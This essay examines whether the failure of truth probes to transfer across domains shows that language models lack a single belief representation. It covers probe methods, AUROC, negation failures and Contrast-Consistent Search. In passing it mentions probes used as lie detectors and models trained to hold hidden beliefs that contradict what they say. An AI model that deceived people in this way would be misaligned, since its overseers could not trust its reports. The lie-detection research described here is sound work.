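# Do failures of truth probes show that language models have no single belief representation?

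## What truth probes read and how their generalization is tested

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes partly to catch falsehoods that nobody could detect from the model's text alone. Probes are also of theoretical interest, because a probe that worked on every subject would be some evidence that the model has a single internal marker for what it treats as true. Many probes work on only some subjects. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities may fail on other kinds of statements. Researchers disagree about whether such a failure reveals something about the model or only about the probe.

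### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" picks up information from all the words before it. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high probability.

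An activation is the vector a model computes at one token position after one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and a probe usually reads one of them.

Which one? Attention runs only forwards, so the final token is the natural choice: it alone can have received information from the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also had experimental grounds for reading near the end. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Some swaps pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The effective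 ones sat over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and over the last tokens of the prompt, where the answer was about to appear. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the end of the statement to hold its truth value, and for this model they read the full stop at layer 15. (In the 70-billion-parameter model the full stop played this role for city statements but not for Spanish vocabulary.)

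When the model writes its own answer, a probe's score depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, predicted whether Mistral-7b-instruct had answered trivia questions correctly. On the AUROC scale defined below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe on the last generated token scored 0.71, and a probe on the tokens of the answer itself ("Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) scored 0.85. The layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of simple city statements almost perfectly from layer 4, but their probe for one-step sums still scored only about 0.65 at layer 12 and had not yet peaked. A difference between the two kinds of statement at one early layer therefore mostly reflects how early in the network the truth of each becomes readable.

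### Two ways to fit a probe

The standard probe is linear. Write $h$ for the activation, $w$ for a vector of weights of the same length and $b$ for a single number, the bias. Then

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that best fit a set of statements with known labels. The vector $w$ is the truth direction, and moving an activation along it moves the probe's output towards "true". The bias sets the point where the classification changes between "false" and "true". Poulis and colleagues avoid needing a bias by first subtracting the average training activation from every activation, so they only have to learn a direction.

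Marks and Tegmark proposed something simpler. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

This difference of means requires no optimization, and it can point in a different direction from $w$. Suppose the activations also vary with the sentence's topic, along a direction that is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt $w$ to cancel the variation due to topic, which improves classification on the training statements but moves $w$ away from the truth direction. Topic does not affect the difference of means as long as topics are balanced between true and false statements. If the true and false statements also differ in some other way, such as length, $\theta$ will include that difference too. Both methods find whatever separates the examples they are given, so whether they find truth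 depends on the choice of examples.

### The transfer test

To test whether a probe has learned more than the quirks of its training set, researchers train it on one kind of statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and apply it unchanged to another, such as "Penguins can fly". Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of one dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the whole of every other dataset. Some probes transferred well. Those trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons between numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

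The usual score for transfer is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one, while 0.5 means that the probe ranks true and false statements in the new domain no better than chance.

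A score near 0, by contrast, means that the probe ranks nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, which it could not do unless its direction carried information about truth in the new domain. Flipping the sign of $w$ would bring the score close to 1. When Poulis and colleagues applied their city probe to negated city statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on their comparison datasets, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. A direction fitted to the first kind would therefore tend to rank false statements of the second kind above true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds separated along a common direction.

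Published transfer scores do not always show such reversals. Orgad and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, so a score of 0.1 would appear as 0.9. This is a sensible way to measure whether the direction carries any information about correctness in the new task, but it does not show whether the same decoding rule, including its sign, works on both tasks.

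Unlike AUROC, accuracy (the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly) depends on a threshold. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities might score true ones around +2 and false ones around −2, with the threshold at 0. If the change of subject shifts the activations so that every statement about animals scores 3 points higher, true ones score around +5 and false ones around +1. The probe then classifies them all as true, and its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 50%. Its AUROC is still 1, because the direction still separates true statements from false ones and only the threshold is wrong. Re-centring the activations on the average for animal statements would fix this without any labels, provided that true and false statements are about equally common among them.

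Shifting every input by the same amount does not change a linear probe's AUROC, because it adds the same constant to every score. If the probe is a small neural network, the shift can change the order of the scores. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used small neural networks as probes for lie detection and found that access to more of the model's layers did not always help on types of lie absent from the training data.

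Even a sound transfer AUROC has to be compared with the AUROC of a probe trained on the target statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country, and applied it to statements that count over five cities. It scored 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the transferred probe missed most of the available linear signal. For sums with three operations, under one of their prompts, even a probe trained on those sums reached only 0.59. A low transfer score on such sums would be almost no evidence about whether the model represents truth the same way in arithmetic and geography, because linear probes of this kind found little signal in the sums even when trained on them.

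Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that a probe can score well because the wording of the statements gives the label away, so one should first check how well a classifier does from the text alone. Both this baseline and the best attainable score vary between datasets, so a drop in a probe's score from one dataset to another may come from the data rather than the model.

### Comparing two truth directions

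Researchers also compare probes directly, by the angle between their weight vectors. The cosine similarity of two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between probes trained on two domains is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A value near 0 is only weak evidence that the model encodes truth separately in the two domains. For example, if activations have only two coordinates and the second is almost constant across all statements, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank the statements almost identically, even though their cosine is −0.92. They differ only in the weight they give the second coordinate, which hardly varies.

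Real activations are a good deal like this. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions, effectively occupy fewer than 100. They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

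In the two-coordinate example, this version of the cosine is close to 1, as it should be. Across the dataset pairs tested, it accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine is therefore only weak evidence that transfer will be poor.

### What the labels stand for

All of this assumes labels, and researchers use "truth" for at least three things. Marks and Tegmark label whether an input statement is true. For example, the model processes "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which someone else wrote, and the label is false. They explicitly exclude question answering, deception and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly.

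Orgad and colleagues, like Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, label the correctness of the model's own answers. They ask the model a question and mark its answer right or wrong against a reference. These labels depend on the model, since two models will err on different questions, and they don't necessarily track any assessment of the finished sentence. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia experiment, a probe at the end of the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, before the model had produced any of its answer. The probe therefore could not have been reading an assessment of the finished answer. It may have been reading something closer to whether the model could handle the question.

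The debate about belief concerns what a model takes to be true, which nobody can label directly. Suppose a model has learned, incorrectly, that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven. When it is shown the true statement "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", it takes the statement to be false. If asked for the capital, it answers "New Haven", which is incorrect but which it takes to be true. A perfect detector of this model's beliefs would be marked wrong in both cases, because the usual labels record whether a statement is actually true.

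Researchers get around this problem in two ways. The first is to use only statements that the model can be expected to get right, so that truth can stand in for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this as a starting point but acknowledge its limits. It excludes disputed claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On the settled claims that remain, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so a probe may be detecting any of these instead. The second is to treat the model's own answers as its beliefs. Ying and colleagues record the model's answer to a question asked without any context, then look for cases where the model changes that answer to agree with a user. This comes closer to measuring belief, but it assumes that the model's answers without context are sincere.

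If a probe trained on the truth of input statements fails to predict whether a model's own answers are correct, this may be because the two sets of labels measure different things.

### The argument in dispute

Stripped down, the case against a single belief representation runs as follows.

1. If a model had one belief representation, a good probe would find it and would transfer to other domains.
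2. Probes do not transfer.
3. So the model has no single belief representation.

Orgad and colleagues conclude from poor transfer between tasks that "LLMs encode multiple, distinct notions of truth". Azizian and colleagues likewise conclude from failed transfer, and from the angles between their probes, that there is no universal truth signal. Ying and colleagues call this inference flawed because a general truth direction may exist that the probe missed.

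The argument is valid, and many failures support its second premise, although some are reversals, some are matters of degree, and some pairs of datasets transfer well. The dispute is over the first premise. Suppose the average difference between true and false city statements is (1, 3), where the 1 belongs to a component that all domains share and the 3 to one specific to cities. A difference-of-means probe trained on cities is then (1, 3). If the difference in another domain is (1, −3), the probe will score true statements there 8 lower on average than false ones (1 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8), so it will rank them backwards. Yet both domains contain the shared component, and the probe (1, 0) would have the right sign in each. City statements alone are not enough to tell the two components apart.

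A defender of the argument can reply that the probe in this example was not a good one. If "good" means accurate on the probe's own domain, the example refutes the first line. If it means that the probe isolates the model's belief representation wherever there is one, the first line is nearly true by definition, but the defender then has to support the second line by showing that the probes that failed were good in this stronger sense.

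## What a single belief representation would have to satisfy

Showing that a probe missed a model's belief representation, or that the model has none, requires saying what would count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism inside the model that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and whose marks help determine what the model writes. They set four conditions for calling such a mark belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

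One argument for looking at activations is that a model's behaviour offers too little evidence of its beliefs. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts to learn what they believe, but a language model can't be paid. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models on screening for chronic kidney disease, the game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It found "belief" a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, which suggests that behaviour is more informative than the argument assumes. Still, a model could behave coherently while storing what it takes to be true in several unconnected forms. Such a model could still have beliefs on theories that require no internal representation, but anyone who claims that there is a single representation has to look inside the model.

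### Accuracy

The accuracy condition requires the decoded values to be mostly right on statements about which the model should have true beliefs. If the values are degrees of confidence, Herrmann and Levinstein would score them with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she holds. One such rule pays her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it does not, where $x$ is the probability she announces. If she thinks rain is 70% likely, she expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 70 cents from announcing 1.

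The decoded beliefs must be mostly true because, if a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs so well. If the decoded values were mostly wrong but the model still answered correctly, something else would be producing the answers. The test statements have to be easy, for much the same reason that someone interpreting an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining, not sentences about quantum computing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods. They decided against it because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the internet.

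Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe has found a belief representation, because settled truths are also widely believed, easy to verify and often more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text, at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary. A probe that tracked only text probability would therefore do well on both. This correlation does not hold for negated statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that otherwise accurate probes did badly on them.

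Testing a probe on more kinds of statement reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and tested it on statements in a chat format, where it reached an AUROC of 0.92 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper still acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

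### Coherence

Coherence has two parts. The decoded values must be consistent, so that a confidence of 0.9 in "Paris is in France" goes with 0.1 in "Paris is not in France", and "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoding method must also be rich, meaning that it works on logical combinations of sentences as well as on the sentences themselves. If it can read the model's beliefs about Paris and Proust, it should also be able to read the model's belief in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

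Without coherence, there would often be no fact about what the model believes. Suppose a probe found a model confident that seven is larger than two but doubtful that two is smaller than seven. Together, these readings would not amount to a view about which number is larger.

Coherence is attractive partly because researchers can test it without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's confidence in "even" and its confidence in "odd" must add up to 1. Because the test doesn't depend on the answers, however, coherence is too weak to identify belief. A rule that gave 50% to every simple statement and to its negation would pass the test without using any information from the model. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) notes that probes which all give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads are coherent,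 and proposes also rewarding probes for being decisive.

Decisiveness does not solve the problem either. Truth in an imaginary world where Chicago is in Canada is decisive and perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about truth at other possible worlds, and also about what most Westerners believe. (Majority belief is only roughly coherent. If 60% of people accept one claim and 60% accept another, as few as 20% may accept both.)

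Neither people nor models are perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the probabilities it measured, but most needed only modest adjustments to become coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against the law of total probability and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. Under this law, the probability of an event equals the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance.

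All of this concerns beliefs at one moment. People's beliefs also hang together over time, and the standard Bayesian account says how. If $P_0$ gives someone's degrees of belief and the strongest thing she then learns is $E$, her new degrees of belief should be

$$P_1 = P_0(\,\cdot \mid E).$$

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief representation in a language model must satisfy anything similar. They hesitate to require stability during training, when the weights are changing. They think it may be reasonable to require that new information within a single conversation not usually dislodge certain beliefs, but they are waiting for better measurement techniques before making this a condition. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured updating and found that larger and more capable pre-trained models revise their probabilities more consistently with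 Bayes' theorem. But without a condition on change, we cannot use the other four conditions to tell whether a model has revised a belief properly when its probe reading reverses mid-conversation.

### Use, and Harding's conditions on representation

The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it produces its output. Beliefs guide action, but a probe can succeed by reading information that later layers do not use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella, but after a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it recommends the newspaper. This change would be evidence that the model had been using the representation.

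Real cases are harder to interpret because the effect of a belief depends on what else drives the output. A model trying to deceive someone needs to track the truth as much as an honest one does, but it will produce quite different text. The effects of grammatical features are simpler to predict. If one edits a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it had predicted "are".

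That example also shows that being used is not enough to make a representation a belief, because the model uses its representation of number, which is not a belief about whether anything is true. Even a representation of what is true need not be a belief when the model uses it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of imagining, which represents the world as being some way but is not defective if the world is not that way. A model writing a story might rely on a record of what is true in the story to keep the plot consistent.

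Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, had already asked when a pattern of activations represents a property such as grammatical number. She gives three conditions:

- Information. The activations must carry information about the property. Formally, the mutual information $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$ must be high enough, where $Z$ is the property, $h$ the activation and $H$ a measure of uncertainty. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that it is.
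- Use. Reducing this information, while leaving information about other properties alone, must make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the intervention brings the two to 50% each, the model was using the information about number. A change from "is" to "was" would show nothing of the kind, since "was" is still singular.
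- Misrepresentation. The activations must be able to get the property wrong. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting that representation to "noun" should then make it more inclined to accept the sentence.

Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy and use conditions to Harding's information and use conditions. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in her account.

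Harding's three conditions for representation do not require uniformity, so a model can meet them in each domain without representing truth in the same way across domains. She defines representation relative to a task, and her information condition allows a new probe for each task. A model could therefore meet all three conditions for both cities and sums even if its truth directions for the two were unrelated or opposite.

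Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to treating representation as relative to a task. If someone has a map of Toronto, the map should help explain how she gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He also finds Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition too vague. He would require that the representation be a causal part of the mechanism behind the behaviour, and that the behaviour persist under small changes in circumstances.

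### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one decoding rule to work across domains. A representation that gave the right values for relations between numbers but not for the locations of cities would not be uniform. This condition matters because belief probes are most valuable in domains where nobody knows the answers, and nobody can fit a new probe or check an old one there. Uniformity is not sufficient alone either, because one rule could distinguish English sentences from French ones in every domain, which has nothing to do with belief.

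Herrmann and Levinstein apply the condition strictly, counting two decoding rules if a model stores truth along the same dimension for two subjects but with the direction reversed. This seems right for anyone who has only a linear probe, because without labelled examples they could not tell that a reversal, like the one between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, had made their readings backwards.

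The answer can also depend on the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that, in this model, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the corresponding direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in somewhat later layers, and the same in still later ones.

What counts as uniform also depends on the techniques available. Marks and Tegmark's results indicate that truth becomes readable at later layers for logically more complex sentences. This makes sense if the model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". At present, having to search for the right layer for each kind of sentence would count against uniformity. But if a theory predicted the layer for any sentence, one procedure would cover every sentence, and Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation highly uniform even though it moved between layers.

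By the same reasoning, if a theory could predict from the sentence alone when the sign flips, the two decoding rules should count as one. The strict requirement about signs is best read as applying to simple linear probes.

However, there must be limits on what the decoder that reads beliefs from a model's activations can do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's contextual word vectors contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore reconstruct the sentence from the activation and check it against an encyclopaedia. Its results would be accurate, coherent and uniform, but all the knowledge would be in the decoder rather than the model.

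*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrary non-linear functions to relate the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. The paper reports matches of over 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

Harding proposes limiting the decoder to probes that plausibly stand in for how the model's own later layers read the information. This would rule out using an encyclopaedia as the decoder. She suggests that the probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both constraints as open to revision.

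Some decoders more complex than a single direction might meet this requirement. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes probes that recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" by finding that the vectors for Greg and Italy share a value in one part of the activation space. These probes use the model's own way of linking a person to a place.

### A fact about the model or about the researcher?

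Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it ensures that a representation is useful to the people studying the model. This makes it harder to infer from failed probes that a model has no single belief representation. Two researchers could study the same model ten years apart, and the first, using linear probes, could find no uniform representation, while the second finds one with the help of a theory of where to look. Since the model's weights are the same, the first result must have depended partly on the researcher's tools.

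How complicated a decoding rule must be to work in every domain is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone has found the rule. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, ten domains with unrelated truth directions require 40,960 fitted weights, and an eleventh requires another 4,096 and a new set of labels. If the domains share a direction whose sign flips predictably, 4,096 weights and a statement of when the sign flips are enough for all eleven. Convenience does play a part in deciding how complicated a rule can be and still count as a single rule.

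Yetman's point about maps gives a reason for uniformity that does not depend on convenience. A single belief representation would help explain a model's behaviour on many subjects at once, whereas ten separate ones would need ten explanations. Uniformity also depends on how later layers use the information. If they process the truth of a statement about a city and the truth of a sum in the same way, the model uses the two as one kind of information, even if the encoding is awkward for an outside observer.

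### Four possible findings

Herrmann and Levinstein's account allows four findings about a given model. The simplest is that one fixed direction, at one layer and with one sign, tracks truth in every domain. They present this as an extreme case and expect real models to fall short of it. A model might instead have a single, more complex decoding rule, in which the layer or sign varies with the sentence in a way that a theory can predict.

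A model might also have several codes that together track truth, for instance one direction for geography and an unrelated one for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Finally, the model might not track truth at all. Its activations would then separate true from false statements only where truth coincides with some other property, such as how probable the text is.

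| Finding | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for a linear probe | Yes |
| One more complex decoding rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows the rule | Yes |
| Several codes | Yes, each in its own domain | Within a domain; doubtful for sentences that combine domains | No | Yes, each in its own domain |
| No tracking of truth | Only where another property coincides with truth | Possible, but not as a representation of truth | No truth code to test | Not as a representation of truth |

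The last column needs its own evidence because a direction could separate true statements from false ones perfectly in every domain without affecting what the model writes. Such a direction would not be a belief representation.

If a probe trained on statements about cities fails on arithmetic, the failure is compatible with every row of the table. That includes the first row, because the probe may have mixed a shared truth direction with something specific to cities.

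The hardest distinction to draw is between one complex decoding rule and several codes, because anyone can write several codes as one rule that lists a direction for each domain, such as one for cities and another for sums. A genuine rule already specifies which layer, direction and sign to use in a new domain, whereas a list can't be extended to that domain until someone labels statements from it.

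Sentences that combine domains offer another test. If a model has separate codes for truth in geography and arithmetic, it is unclear which should apply to "Paris is in France and seven is larger than two". A model that judges such sentences correctly must combine the two truth values somewhere, and that would be a good place to look for a shared code. But the model might have a third code for conjunctions, so one would also have to check whether the direction found there distinguishes true from false when each simple statement appears alone.

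## The first critique: probes that fail on negated sentences

A model that takes "The earth orbits the sun" to be true should take "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" to be false. In 2023, a year before they published their four conditions, Levinstein and Herrmann applied this test to two methods of reading beliefs from a language model, one that trains a probe on labelled statements and one that needs no labels. Both did badly on negated sentences. The experiments in their paper, later published in *Philosophical Studies*, used an early LLaMA model and are now mostly of historical interest, but its arguments apply to probes on any model.

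### Azaria and Mitchell's probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some internal notion of truth just to predict text well. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about other planets.

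To look for this notion, they collected 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the statements for the first five topics from tables. For example, a true statement about an element uses a value from its own row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one uses a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

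The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. At each language model's best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. A network of the same design that read sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models "possess an internal representation of statement accuracy".

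Holding out a topic changes the subject matter but not the grammar, and almost all the statements were affirmative. Azaria and Mitchell also tried the probe on a few extra sentences, including "Humans don't need water" (scored 0.03) and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" (scored 0.08). Both sentences are false, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have got them right.

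### The results on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capital cities. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that roughly half of the new sentences were true. In the first round, they trained the probes only on the original datasets, leaving out the one whose negations they would use for testing. In the second, they added that dataset and the negated sentences from the other topic to the training data.

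| Test statements | Negated sentences in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Negated scientific facts | About companies | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies | None | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negated companies | None | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Negated companies | About scientific facts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

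An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than chance, and reversing each of the probe's predictions would raise it to 0.63. The probe was therefore detecting something related to truth but with the labels reversed, which a badly placed threshold would not normally cause.

If the probe had ignored the word "not", it would have been right about a negated sentence exactly when it was wrong about the original, giving an accuracy of about 0.18. The actual figures lie between 0.18 and 0.5, so negation changed the probe's output somewhat, but not enough. The company results are less clear because, with 550 negated sentences, chance alone moves the score by about two percentage points either way. A score of 0.43 is therefore probably a real reversal, but 0.46 might not be.

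Levinstein and Herrmann found the second-round results "surprisingly poor", given how much the probes had now seen. They inferred that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets, rather than a representation of truth.

This is a reasonable reading of the first round, but the second round is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes tested on negated facts had trained on about 16,000 statements from the original datasets and only 550 negated ones. A probe that got every negated training sentence wrong would have lost only about three percentage points of training accuracy, so training did little to correct errors on negation. The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test sentences. A probe that had learned to associate the words "earth", "orbit" and "sun" with "true" would apply that association to the negated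 sentence, where it is wrong.

The reversal also does not show whether LLaMA 30b had a representation of truth that a better probe could find. A probe that mixed a general truth direction with one that flips under negation could produce the same scores, and later researchers pursued this explanation.

### The trouble with labels

Levinstein and Herrmann expected that training on more negated sentences would produce better probes. Their deeper objection was to labelled data in general. Researchers can label only settled statements, and among these, truth coincides with other properties. A probe that detected whether a statement was "true and commonly believed", or "true and verifiable", would have done just as well on the original datasets.

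If some labels are wrong, such a probe might even do better than one that detected truth. The scientific facts dataset includes "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is widely believed but not clearly true.

This argument may prove too much, because any set of labelled examples fits more than one concept. If people label photographs of cows, the labels fit both "cow" and "cow that the labellers could recognise", yet nobody concludes that cow detectors are impossible. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves compare their problem to a known failure in image recognition, in which a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand may mistake a cow on sand for a camel. The remedy there is to add photographs of cows on sand to the training data.

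The same remedy works for several of their examples. "4,817 + 2,936 = 7,753" is true and easy to label with a calculator, but it is not commonly believed, because hardly anyone has ever thought about it. Common misconceptions are widely believed but false. With enough of both in the training data, "true and commonly believed" no longer fits the labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. They also recommend training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

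It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks "true and verifiable" rather than "true", because someone has to verify a statement before labelling it. This hardly matters for settled questions, where a probe for either property gives the right answer. It matters a great deal for questions nobody can settle, where probes would be most valuable. Researchers may still be able to measure truth, but they have less reason to trust a probe on questions unlike those they checked it on. Similarly, a thermometer calibrated between 0 and 100 degrees may not be accurate at 2,000 degrees. Physicists deal with this by understanding how the thermometer works, and the equivalent for probes would be evidence of how the model uses the information the probe reads.

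A probe can only pick up what is in the activations, so it also matters which rival properties the model is likely to represent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. That makes "commonly believed" a serious rival. There is much less reason to think the model represents "true and verifiable" as a separate feature. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge in a footnote that probes might find a model's representation of truth naturally if it stood out enough.

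Researchers can also test probes against something other than widely accepted facts by using models whose beliefs they have shaped themselves. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

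### Contrast-Consistent Search

The second method uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations that has the logical properties expected of truth.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true. (Levinstein and Herrmann used a statement and its negation.)
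2. Run both texts through the model and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This is meant to remove the obvious difference between the two texts, which is that they end in different words. In practice researchers also rescale the activations.
4. Train a probe that gives the two texts scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ between 0 and 1, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

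$$\underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

5. Average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The consistency term penalizes a probe whose two scores do not add up to 1, but a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy it. The confidence term rules this out, because its penalty is 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. It also pushes scores of 0.6 and 0.4 towards the extremes, even if the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore note that CCS can at best recover what a model believes, not how strongly.

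The two terms do not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

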